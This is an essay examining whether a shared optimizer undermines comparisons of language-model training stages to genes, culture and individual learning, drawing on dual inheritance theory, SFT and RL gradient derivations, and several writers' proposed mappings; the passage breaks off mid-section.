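# Does a shared optimizer undermine the comparison of AI training stages to genes, culture and individual learning?

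## Dual inheritance, the stages of AI training, and the objection

Dual inheritance theory, from evolutionary anthropology, explains human behaviour as the product of two inheritance systems, genes and culture, which evolve side by side and affect each other. People also work things out for themselves by trial and error, which researchers call individual learning. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first on a huge body of text, then on chosen examples, then on feedback about the models' own answers. Some writers have mapped these steps onto genes, culture and individual learning. One objection is that every step adjusts the same set of numbers by the same procedure, so what looks like several channels of influence may be one channel fed with different data.

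Whether the objection works depends partly on how machines learn, and partly on what makes genes and culture two systems in the first place.

### Two systems of inheritance

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the theory much of its mathematical form in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) by adapting models from population genetics. *Culture Is Essential*, an excerpt from their 2005 book, defines culture broadly as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation or other social means. It includes skills, grammar and attitudes as well as beliefs. Most of it is stored in human brains, and people need not be aware of having it.

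Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, sort the differences between individuals by how they arose. People differ genetically because they inherited different genes, culturally because they acquired different behaviour through social learning, and environmentally because they lived through different conditions. Many researchers group cultural differences with environmental ones, such as those caused by climate or diet. Boyd and Richerson think this is a mistake. They treat culture as a second inheritance system because cultural differences, unlike the effects of a cold winter, pass from person to person and so spread, compete and die out in a population much as genes do.

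The two systems work differently, though. Culture passes on *acquired* variation, so others can copy what one person worked hard to learn with much less effort. People can also choose among cultural variants and alter the ones they pick up, but they have no say in which genes they receive. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, list the processes that change a culture over time, and three of them matter here.

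- **Natural selection** acts on culture whenever a habit affects who survives to pass it on. Their example is drunk driving: it kills some of the people who do it, which removes them from the pool of people whom others might imitate.
- **Biased transmission** happens when people choose among variants that already exist. They may judge the variants directly, follow the majority, or copy whoever seems successful.
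- **Guided variation** happens when someone changes a cultural variant through their own learning or invention and then passes on the changed version.

Biased transmission and guided variation are easy to confuse. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, distinguish them by what each needs to work. Biased transmission changes how common a variant is but not the variant itself, so it has no effect in a population where everyone already behaves the same way. Guided variation can work even in that population, because individuals produce the change themselves.

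A set of food taboos in Fiji shows most of these processes. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some large predatory fish carry ciguatera, a toxin that can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk, and 58% of the adults in a random sample had suffered at least one poisoning from seafood. Over 87% of the mothers reported taboos in pregnancy on moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Women could still eat most other fish. Using data from 75 women on 269 pregnancies, the Henrichs estimated the yearly chance of fish poisoning at 7% in ordinary adult life. It was just under 5% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding, about 30% and 60% below the ordinary rate. The estimates depend on the women's recall, and the Henrichs grant that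 something besides the taboos may have lowered the rates.

The women learned the taboos mostly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. Almost a third named elders outside the close family, and almost a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience, and all of those also mentioned other people. So the taboos are culture. The role of the wise women is biased transmission, since one woman received 60 nominations and 111 people received none when the Henrichs asked villagers to name the wise women. For this reason the Henrichs reject models in which people only copy their parents and then adjust by experience.

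Individual reasoning has still had some influence on what the women avoid. A minority also avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. The Henrichs suggest that these women had heard nothing decisive about freshwater eels and extended the rule from morays, which the villagers see as similar. In support, they found that the women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the village consensus on the other foods (87% against 93%), as one would expect if their instruction had been patchier. If such a woman teaches her daughter the longer list, that is guided variation. Genes have a less direct influence. About a fifth of the women avoided the meat of land animals, nearly always pork, and the Henrichs suspect an evolved wariness of meat, which carries more parasites than plants do.

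Individual learning therefore feeds into culture through guided variation, but it is not a third system of inheritance. What a person learns alone is lost when that person dies unless somebody copies it. Any comparison that maps three training stages onto genes, culture and individual learning already treats two inheritance systems and one way of changing them as the same kind of thing.

### How developers train a language model

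A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, and training consists of changing the weights. At each step a program runs the model on some data and computes a *loss*, a single number that is high when the output is bad by some chosen standard. Next it computes the *gradient*, a list that gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. An *optimizer* then turns the gradient into an actual change. In the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is

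new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η is a small number, the learning rate. AdamW, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale the step for each weight. Neither rule refers to where the data came from or what the loss was measuring. The objection starts from that fact.

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*, on text mostly from the web. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After this stage alone, a model does little but continue text. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law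 and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

*Midtraining* uses the same loss on a smaller, better selected set of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) also uses this loss, but on example responses to questions and instructions, which the model learns to predict token by token. SFT datasets have grown. Lambert gives a figure of about 10,000 examples for the standard recipe of 2022, from OpenAI's InstructGPT, and about a million for Tülu 3 two years later. Other language models generated most of the Tülu 3 examples.

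In *preference optimization*, the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. Developers can train a second network, a reward model, to predict these labels, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Or they can skip the reward model and compute a loss directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Either way, the training signal is a comparison, and it can push the model away from a response as well as towards one.

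In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, so RL is one way to do preference optimization. It may also come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. DeepSeek R1 made this second kind of RL famous in early 2025. Its RL took 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for pretraining. Lambert reports that RL's share has grown considerably since.

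Two more terms come up constantly in comparisons of these stages. *On-policy data* are data that the current version of the model produced itself. RL uses them by design, while SFT usually works from a fixed set of responses that somebody or something else wrote. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = the average, over outcomes x drawn from P, of log P(x) − log Q(x)

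It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equal chances, and after more training gives A a chance of 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.37. Taken in the other order it is about 0.51, so the direction matters. RL on language models often includes a penalty of this kind. The model then maximizes

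average reward − β × KL(current model‖starting model)

and a larger β keeps it closer to where it began.

In practice, the stages are less neatly ordered than in textbooks. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, then RL, then SFT again, then more RL. For the second round of SFT, the developers filtered responses from the RL-trained model and included them in a set of about 800,000 examples for imitation. This looks a good deal like guided variation, because a learner copies the recorded results of trial and error. By 2026 several developers had changed the sequence again. Lambert describes how they train copies of a model with RL, each in its own speciality, and then train a single final model that learns from all the copies at once while generating its own text. This method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

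### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection has four premises.

1. In humans, genes, culture and individual learning are distinct channels because they work by different mechanisms.
2. In a language model, every training stage changes behaviour by the same update rule: compute the gradient of a loss and hand it to an optimizer.
3. Every training stage writes its changes into the same store, the weights.
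4. Routes that share an update rule and a store are a single channel, however much their data differ.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that the training stages are one channel. Together with premise 1, this means that the comparison with genes, culture and individual learning fails, because it matches one channel with three.

Premises 2 and 3 are independent, although people who make the objection usually assert them together. A developer can apply one rule to two stores by freezing the pretrained weights, attaching a small set of new ones and training only those with the same optimizer as before. A developer can also apply a second rule to the same store by changing the original weights with *evolution strategies*, which perturb the weights at random and move towards the versions that score best, without using a gradient from backpropagation.

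If two stages share a store, the later one can overwrite what the earlier one put there, which is a real reason to doubt that they are separate. A shared rule gives no such reason, since two unrelated models may both have been trained with AdamW and nobody would call them one channel. Premise 2 therefore adds little on its own, and most of the objection's force comes from premise 3.

Premise 3 is true of the classic pipeline, where each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. It needs a qualification for newer recipes that train specialist models, because much of the RL changes the specialists' weights, and what they learn from it reaches the final model only through distillation. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that the final model still learns everything by gradient descent on one set of weights. But this changes the claim from saying that every stage updates the same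 weights to saying that every stage's influence ends up in them.

Human culture and individual learning also share a store in Boyd and Richerson's account, where people learn a technique from others and later modify the information stored in their brains through their own experience. Boyd and Richerson still count the two as different. Only genes have a separate store, DNA. So if sharing a store were enough to merge two channels, premise 4 would also merge two of the three human channels. Biology and neuroscience would have to settle how far the mechanisms behind these channels differ, and premise 1 assumes an answer.

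The reason given in Premise 1 is also wrong. Boyd and Richerson separate genetic, cultural and environmental differences by how the individual came to have them, not by mechanism. By that standard, anyone who grants that the stages receive "different data" has granted much of what the objection denies. But this reply is incomplete. The French and English pages in a pretraining corpus are different data from different people, and it would be silly to call them two channels. Something else has to distinguish a stage from a portion of the data.

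### Four tests for a separate channel

Dual inheritance theory has no ready-made checklist for neural networks, so the four working tests below were made for this question. Passing them is a matter of degree.

**Source.** Stages can be distinguished by where their information comes from, which is how dual inheritance theorists define cultural variation. For training stages, the useful distinction is between what others wrote, what others judged, and what happened when the model tried something. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT all draw on what others wrote. RL with an automatic checker draws on the results of the model's own attempts. Preference optimization falls between them, because the judgements come from people or other models while the responses may be the model's own.

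**Amount.** This test compares how much information one update can carry. Lambert contrasts SFT, whose signal arrives token by token, with RL from human feedback, whose signal covers a whole response. An example response of 500 tokens supplies 500 targets, whereas a pass-or-fail mark on a response of the same length carries at most one bit. These figures describe the most the training signal can supply, not how much of it the weights retain or how much behaviour changes as a result. The test comes from machine learning, not dual inheritance theory. The closest equivalent in the 1996 models is a pair of costs, one for learning a skill socially and one for learning it alone, but these do not measure information.

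**Separate variation.** Can one change this stage while holding the others fixed, and see a difference in behaviour that results from the change? Dual inheritance theorists reason this way when they argue that a difference between groups is cultural, though they mostly have to rely on historical comparisons. Richerson and Boyd rely on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen about violence in the American South. Southern murder rates are higher than northern ones for quarrels between acquaintances, but not for killings during other crimes. Genes are an unlikely cause because the settlers of both regions came mostly from the same part of Europe. Heat, income and a history of slavery don't fit the pattern either. Nisbett and Cohen also ran an experiment in Michigan that put northerners and southerners in the same situation. An accomplice bumped into some of the participants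 and insulted them, and then a very large football player walked towards each participant down a narrow hall. Northerners gave way at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted, while southerners gave way at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had.

The genetic step is the weak point in that argument because it is supported only by its plausibility, since nobody can raise the same person twice. Researchers can run the corresponding experiment on language models by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model on different data, or two different pretrained models on the same data.

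**Survival.** A training stage passes this test if its contribution can still be found after a later stage has changed the same weights. Boyd and Richerson describe a close counterpart in culture, which they argue needs both transmission from one brain to another and persistence, meaning that people keep what they learned until others learn it from them. Persistence fails if people forget, or if their own experience leads them to do the thing differently. In their models, natural selection favours people who leave their culture unmodified when individual learning is demanding or error-prone and when the environment varies, but not too much. The parallel is inexact because Boyd and Richerson use persistence to decide whether there is any culture at all, while the survival test applies to the contribution of a single stage. This test bears most directly on premise 3, because overwriting is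 the main thing a shared store makes possible.

Pretraining and SFT are nearly alike on the first two tests, source and amount, because both consist of text from others and both supply a target for every token. Any evidence that they are separate channels will have to come from separate variation and survival. RL with a checker differs from both in source and amount, even with the same optimizer, and no experiment is needed to show this.

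## Proposed mappings and how exposed each is to the objection

Writers who compare AI training with human inheritance disagree about where pretraining, the largest stage, belongs. Some pair it with genes and others with culture, while two critics of the genetic comparison think all of training is more like one long lifetime of learning. A shared optimizer weakens some of these mappings but not others, depending on whether they require the stages to differ in update rule, in where they store information, or only in where the information comes from.

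### Pretraining as genes

Samuel Hammond gives the shortest version of the genetic pairing in *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024), an essay on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He uses AI vocabulary to describe people. In his account, evolution gave humans millions of years of "pre-training", and social learning then added "post-training", the usual name for later stages such as fine-tuning and RL. Social learning is faster and more adaptable because it happens within a generation. Hammond also compares living under social norms to constant RL from human feedback, with everyone else in the group as the raters. He doesn't give solitary trial and error a separate stage.

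Hammond's mapping requires only a slow stage that lays a foundation and a faster one that builds on it, and language models have both regardless of the optimizer. The comparison is less safe in the other direction, when someone infers something about machines from what is true of people. Schooling doesn't change a child's DNA, but fine-tuning does change the weights that pretraining produced. Concluding from the analogy that post-training must leave a model's "nature" intact assumes that the results of the two stages are stored separately, but in the classic pipeline they are stored in the same weights.

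Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, arrived at a similar pairing as an engineer. In his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Nobody is going to re-run evolution, he argues, so developers use internet documents to give a network with billions of weights a workable starting point for RL. In an October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he points out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. It can't have learned this by reinforcement, so evolution must have built it in. Pretraining gives a model a comparable head start, but does so by imitating what people have put online, which is why he thinks developers are making something more like ghosts than animals.

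Karpathy therefore concedes from the start that the mechanism differs from evolution's. He is comparing roles, and a training stage can give RL a head start whether or not RL has its own update rule.

Patel also pressed Karpathy on how much evolution can pass down. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse. (Three billion letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his case stronger.) He argued that evolution must therefore mostly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. It fills the network with facts and builds circuits that can, for instance, pick up a pattern from the prompt. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", but described this as research still to be done. If he is right, only part of what pretraining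 does resembles evolution, and developers currently get that part together with the knowledge.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks Patel underestimates evolution. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argues that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The zebra example seems to support him. But so few bits are still very different from a corpus of trillions of tokens, which is one reason to look for another pairing.

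### Pretraining as culture

The other reason is that people wrote the corpus. Predicting the next word of human text is a kind of imitation, so what a model learns from it counts as culture by Boyd and Richerson's definition. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues' view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) also places pretraining with culture. They compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into something usable, such as a price. On their account, a job-seeker who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. RL from human feedback fits the same pattern, because tens of thousands of human raters supply the judgements.

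The objection barely affects this view, because Farrell and colleagues classify by source and hold that the algorithms are "not really the key to the models' success". They could agree that pretraining, SFT and preference optimization are one channel and call that channel culture.

Their view fits less well with RL that uses an automatic checker. When a program runs a model's code and reports that it failed, the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or text. Farrell and colleagues say only that the newest "chain of thought" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, regularly begin from dialogue with their users. That explains where some of the questions come from, but not the part of the training signal that comes from the model's own attempts, and this gap grows as RL takes up more of training. Even so, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still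 call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Shalizi (2025), writing on his own site, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process by which culture passes between minds, as writing and sound recording do. By that definition, a language model is part of the route between one person and another, much like a library, whereas dual inheritance theory is about the people at either end. Farrell and colleagues establish that the information in the weights is cultural, but treating the model itself as a learner with several channels requires a further claim, which they would probably reject.

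### Training as one lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, does take that step, and he rejects the pairing with genes because what individuals learn is not preserved by evolution. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to people who predict that AI will suddenly leap ahead because human abilities did. He argues that in most species, everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans avoid some of this loss by passing part of what they learn to the next generation through culture.

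The loss is enormous by his arithmetic. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

Developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than running a learner for billions of steps, deleting it, and then slightly adjusting the starting point of its successor. Pope grants that each new model starts from scratch, a bit like a new generation. He thinks starting over matters much less than it did for animals, because each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing the old computation would not add much.

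Pope's account of evolutionary history is open to challenge. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to his essay, calls part of it misleading. Boyd and Richerson would object too, since they think that culture is common among animals and only cumulative culture is rare. If they are right, some of what other animals learn outlasts the animal that learned it. But these objections don't affect Pope's description of AI training.

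According to the objection, the stages are one channel because training keeps changing one set of weights. Pope starts from the same fact but concludes that training resembles a single lifetime, because it has no separate outer loop. He describes human culture as better "training data" for the next generation's learning. On that view, pretraining on human text would be social learning. This mapping doesn't require separate optimizers, because people also use one brain for what they are taught and what they discover.

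Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a different complaint, which is that evolution is a poor model of how engineers build things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he breaks the evolution analogy into three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can work out almost anything a person can:

- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches automatically for an inner one.
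- The outer algorithm does the real design work, and people don't understand the result.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer one running.

Byrnes expects AGI to satisfy two of these at most. Automated search is good at finding algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run and rests on a few simple principles, so researchers have designed the well-known ones themselves. If a search had to run a brain-like learner for months before scoring it, he argues, the programmers would look inside, form a theory about what went wrong and fix it rather than wait for the next automatic adjustment.

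Byrnes concedes that the evolution analogy might fit a system that gains a large stock of knowledge in training and can then extend it by itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already did part of this. In 2021 Byrnes doubted that it would develop the rest, partly because training puts little pressure on a model to learn how to find answers it has already stored.

### Code as the genome

Byrnes proposes a replacement mapping called "genome = code". The genome corresponds to the repository of code that trains and runs a model, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to a trained model. Engineers fill the role of evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach much about it. He allows evolution at most a minor counterpart, an automated search over a handful of settings.

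The objection does the least damage to the mapping that treats code as the genome and everything gradient descent does as lifetime learning. Gradient descent doesn't write the code, and the code isn't in the weights, so the genetic channel has its own store and its own way of changing. Within lifetime learning, one can still classify pretraining and SFT as social and RL with a checker as individual, based on source alone. As in humans, the genome has one store, and social and individual learning share another.

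The code specifies little content. Two models can share an architecture and an optimizer and still behave very differently, whereas genes seem to shape particular likes and fears, such as the wariness of meat that the Henrichs suspect in Fiji. The best counterpart to an inborn liking is probably the reward function. Byrnes imagines a designer of humans installing a sweetness detector on the tongue and connecting it to reward, and a developer who writes a program to score answers is doing something similar. RL would then combine rewards from the "genome" with experience from the model's own attempts. Human trial and error is a similar mixture, because what counts as a good result depends partly on evolved tastes and pains. A reward model trained on human ratings fits less neatly, since its standards come from other people.

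Klemen Kotar and Greta Tuckute's *Model Connectomes* (2025) starts from a point close to the objection, that a standard network goes through a single large training procedure "without inherited constraints". They add an outer loop that stands in for evolution. The model inherits a "connectome", named after the wiring diagram of a brain, from this loop and then trains on 100 million tokens, an amount chosen to be on the scale of a child's development. It did as well as or better than two closely matched control models on language tasks and in matching human behaviour and brain data. The work is preliminary and small in scale, but it gives a concrete idea of what developers would have to add to get a second inheritance system, if ordinary training has only one.

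### In-context learning as the second channel

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* accepts nearly all of the objection. It begins with several ways in which training differs from human learning. Training is separate from use, while people learn all the time. Training also takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person sees. Teaching a model a new skill by fine-tuning requires a large dataset, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. Training on one skill can also ruin another.

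He argues that all gradient descent, whether in pretraining, fine-tuning or RL, corresponds to evolution, and that people have been comparing training with the wrong thing. Both processes are slow, use a lot of resources and lose earlier gains. He adds that, under certain assumptions, natural selection follows a gradient. Human learning, in his view, corresponds to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from the instructions or examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

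Buckman can accept that the training stages share a rule and a store and are therefore one channel, because his second channel lies outside training. That channel must have a store other than the weights, and it uses the KV cache, a working memory where the model keeps some of the intermediate values, or activations, that it computes for each token it reads. Patel compared the sizes of the two stores for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, the weights come to about 0.07 bits per token. Each token in the prompt adds 320 kilobytes to the cache, about 35 million times as much.

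These figures measure storage, and much of what is stored may be redundant. Mowshowitz similarly argues that most training tokens contain little that is new, so the weights have less to store than the raw token count suggests. Even so, the difference is easy to see in practice. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. He notes that a model answers questions about a book much better with the chapter in the prompt.

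It's less clear that in-context learning has a different update rule. Patel suggested that it isn't gradient descent, but Karpathy wasn't so sure. He recalled work in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers lying on a line and had it predict the next one. They found similarities to gradient descent in how the trained network made its predictions, and he thought they had also set a network's weights by hand so that its layers carried out gradient descent. Perhaps a language model runs a small version of gradient descent as it reads. If so, Buckman's two channels would share an update rule but still be separate because of where they store their changes, since one set disappears when the session ends and the other doesn't.

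*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) makes a similar pairing and proposes a way to test it. It compares fixed weights to the genotype and the prompt to a cue from the environment. Its biological example is *Daphnia*, a water flea that grows defences when it detects predators, so the same genes can produce different bodies. The paper also draws a parallel with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that at first needs a cue appears without one after generations of selection. In some training runs, a model first solves a task from the context and later solves it from its weights. Biologists expect flexibility where cues are reliable and fixed traits where the environment is stable. If the correspondence is right, adding noise at either timescale should change which kind of learning a model comes to rely on. Either result would provide a kind of evidence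 that most of these analogies don't offer.

The main drawback of Buckman's version is that it has no separate place for culture. A prompt can contain a textbook chapter or the error message from a program the model has just run, and both count as "human learning". One could separate them by source again, but then there seems to be no reason not to separate training data the same way. Buckman himself has doubts, because large models have more weights than the human genome has letters, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn.

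The weights also take in things that a genome can't. For instance, DeepSeek R1's second round of SFT passed on what an earlier version had learned through RL, which is a cultural kind of inheritance.

### Where pretraining belongs

| Mapping | Pretraining corresponds to | Later training corresponds to | What the mapping needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Genes | Social learning | A slow stage, then a faster one |
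| Karpathy | Genes, loosely | Learning that starts from them | A starting point for RL |
| Farrell and colleagues | Culture | Culture, for human feedback | Different sources |
| Byrnes | Lifetime learning | Lifetime learning | A separate store and rule for the code |
| Buckman | Evolution | Evolution | Separate stores for weights and context |

None of these mappings depends on pretraining and RL having different update rules. The optimizer doesn't settle the disagreement about pretraining either, because gradient descent is no more like cultural transmission than it is like the copying of DNA.

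The source of the information in pretraining is quite a strong reason to compare pretraining to culture rather than genes, given how dual inheritance theorists define culture. The amount of information also supports this comparison. People can choose among cultural variants and a model can't choose its pretraining corpus, but counting that difference in favour of genes would make SFT genetic as well, since a model can't choose its fine-tuning data either.

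The remaining argument for comparing pretraining to genes is that it provides a foundation, which comes first and which later learning works within but doesn't replace. Coming first doesn't make something genetic, since a child's first language also comes first and is part of culture. The foundation must also resist change to some degree, which experiments can test. If pretraining acts like a genome, two models with different pretraining should still differ after identical fine-tuning, and they may well respond to it differently. If a modest amount of later training removes the difference, there is little reason left to call pretraining genetic.

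## One gradient formula for imitation and for reward

The optimizer performs only the last step of a training update. Defenders of the objection can strengthen it by pointing out that the gradient the optimizer receives also has a common form in pretraining, SFT and RL. Several papers from 2025 treat imitation and reward as two settings of a single formula. If they are right, the stages share nearly the whole calculation.

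### The two gradients

Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x. The expression ∇ log p(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. Pretraining and SFT both move them along

average, over pairs (x, y) in the data, of ∇ log p(y|x)

This is the gradient of the familiar −log p loss with its sign reversed, because training goes down the loss. In pretraining, x is the text so far and y is the next token. RL moves the weights along

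average, over responses y that the model writes itself, of (R − b) × ∇ log p(y|x)

where R is the reward for the response and b is a baseline, often the average reward on that prompt.

Lambert derives the RL formula, known as the policy gradient, from the expected reward, which is the sum of p(y|x) × R over all possible responses. Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of R × ∇p. Since ∇p equals p × ∇ log p, this sum is the average of R × ∇ log p over the model's own responses, which a developer can estimate by sampling some. Subtracting b from R makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change it on average, because probabilities sum to one and ∇ log p therefore averages to zero.

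*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular RL algorithm for reasoning tasks, gets its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response receives an advantage, which takes the place of R − b:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same number. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the group has no effect. GRPO also limits how much one batch of responses can change the model.

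### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that the imitation gradient can be written as an RL gradient. In the RL version, the model writes its own response y to a prompt x and earns a reward of 1 if y exactly matches the demonstrated response y*, and 0 otherwise. Each update is multiplied by 1/p(y|x). The model writes y* with probability p(y*|x), which this weight cancels, so the average update is ∇ log p(y*|x), the SFT gradient. SFT is therefore a policy gradient with a very sparse reward and an unusual weight.

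Other papers reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset, with an advantage of 1 for every demonstrated token. *S-GRPO* (2026) recovers the SFT loss from GRPO by making the reference answer the only response in the group and fixing its reward at 1. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) traces the general idea to 2024, when Shao and colleagues wrote many post-training methods as ∇ log p times a coefficient that depends on the method.

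Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from a single objective:

expected reward − μ × KL(demonstrator‖model)

Its gradient is the RL gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient. They conclude that developers can train on both at once "without intrinsic conflict".

This is the strongest form of the objection, but the shared formula is weak evidence that imitation and reward learning are alike. For a prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, one can write *any* change in the model's preferences among them as a weighted sum of ∇ log p terms. Even a method that rewarded wrong answers would fit the formula.

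Wu and colleagues' version is also impossible to run on whole responses in practice. A model that gives each token of a 500-token demonstration an 80% chance would write the complete demonstration about once in 10^48 attempts, and training would then have to weight that success by about 10^48. Wu and colleagues call the RL reading a theoretical lens, and their own method still trains on demonstrations in the ordinary way. The rewriting can be done token by token, where matches are common, but *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that each token still follows a stretch of the demonstration, not text that the model wrote. The model therefore gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

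The rewriting has still been useful. Wu and colleagues suspected that the 1/p weight makes SFT generalise badly, because it produces very large updates on tokens to which the model gives low probability. They cancelled the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, and called the result dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose by 15.66 points with DFT and 2.09 with SFT. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard school competition, SFT lowered the score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%.

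SFT and DFT used the same demonstrations, so "one channel fed with different data" doesn't fully describe how training methods differ. The coefficient also matters. But the large difference in their results isn't enough to make SFT and DFT separate channels, since both copy the same solutions.

### Three answers to one question

An example shows what the common formula leaves open. A model chooses among answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. B and C are both correct, but a demonstrator always shows C.

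The probabilities come from three scores called *logits*, one for each answer. The model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. A higher logit means a likelier answer. For SFT, the gradient on each logit is 1 for the demonstrated answer or 0 for the others, minus the answer's current probability. For RL, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the expected gradient as

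probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward here is 0.3, because the model is right 30% of the time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT gradient | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Expected RL gradient | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Probability after one SFT step of size 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Probability after one RL step of size 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

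SFT lowers the logit of B, although B is correct, because nobody demonstrated it. RL raises B's logit twice as much as C's, because the model already gives B twice as often. B's probability rises slightly in the first SFT step, but only because A's logit falls much faster. After that, B's probability declines, and with enough SFT the model gives only C.

RL takes the model somewhere else. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two answers earn the same top reward, the one that starts out likelier keeps gaining on the other. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an AI alignment group, has the same setup of three answers with two equally good, and there the likelier one eventually takes over. So if RL follows the exact gradient for long enough, the model ends up giving almost nothing but B. The two methods start from the same model and improve its accuracy,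 yet they finish on different answers. (C is also further than B from where the model began, as measured by KL divergence, which matters for forgetting.)

Real RL uses a limited number of sampled responses, so chance also affects the result. When Geodesic simulated this, starting with the two good answers equally likely, some runs settled on one and some on the other. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate made the runs differ more.

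The example also qualifies Lv and colleagues' remark about conflict. Their combined gradient is well defined, and with μ = 0.1 it is (−0.28, +0.12, +0.16). But its two parts push the logit of B in opposite directions, and for any μ above 0.7 that logit falls. Their training method, which switches between SFT and RL according to how often the model's attempts succeed, beat SFT followed by GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. Choosing between the two signals would bring little benefit if they were interchangeable.

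### Who wrote the answers

SFT pushes wrong answers down, as RL does. In the table, SFT lowers A by 0.70 and RL lowers it by 0.21, because raising one answer's probability always leaves less for the others. The difference is that RL lowers A without lowering B, whereas SFT lowers both.

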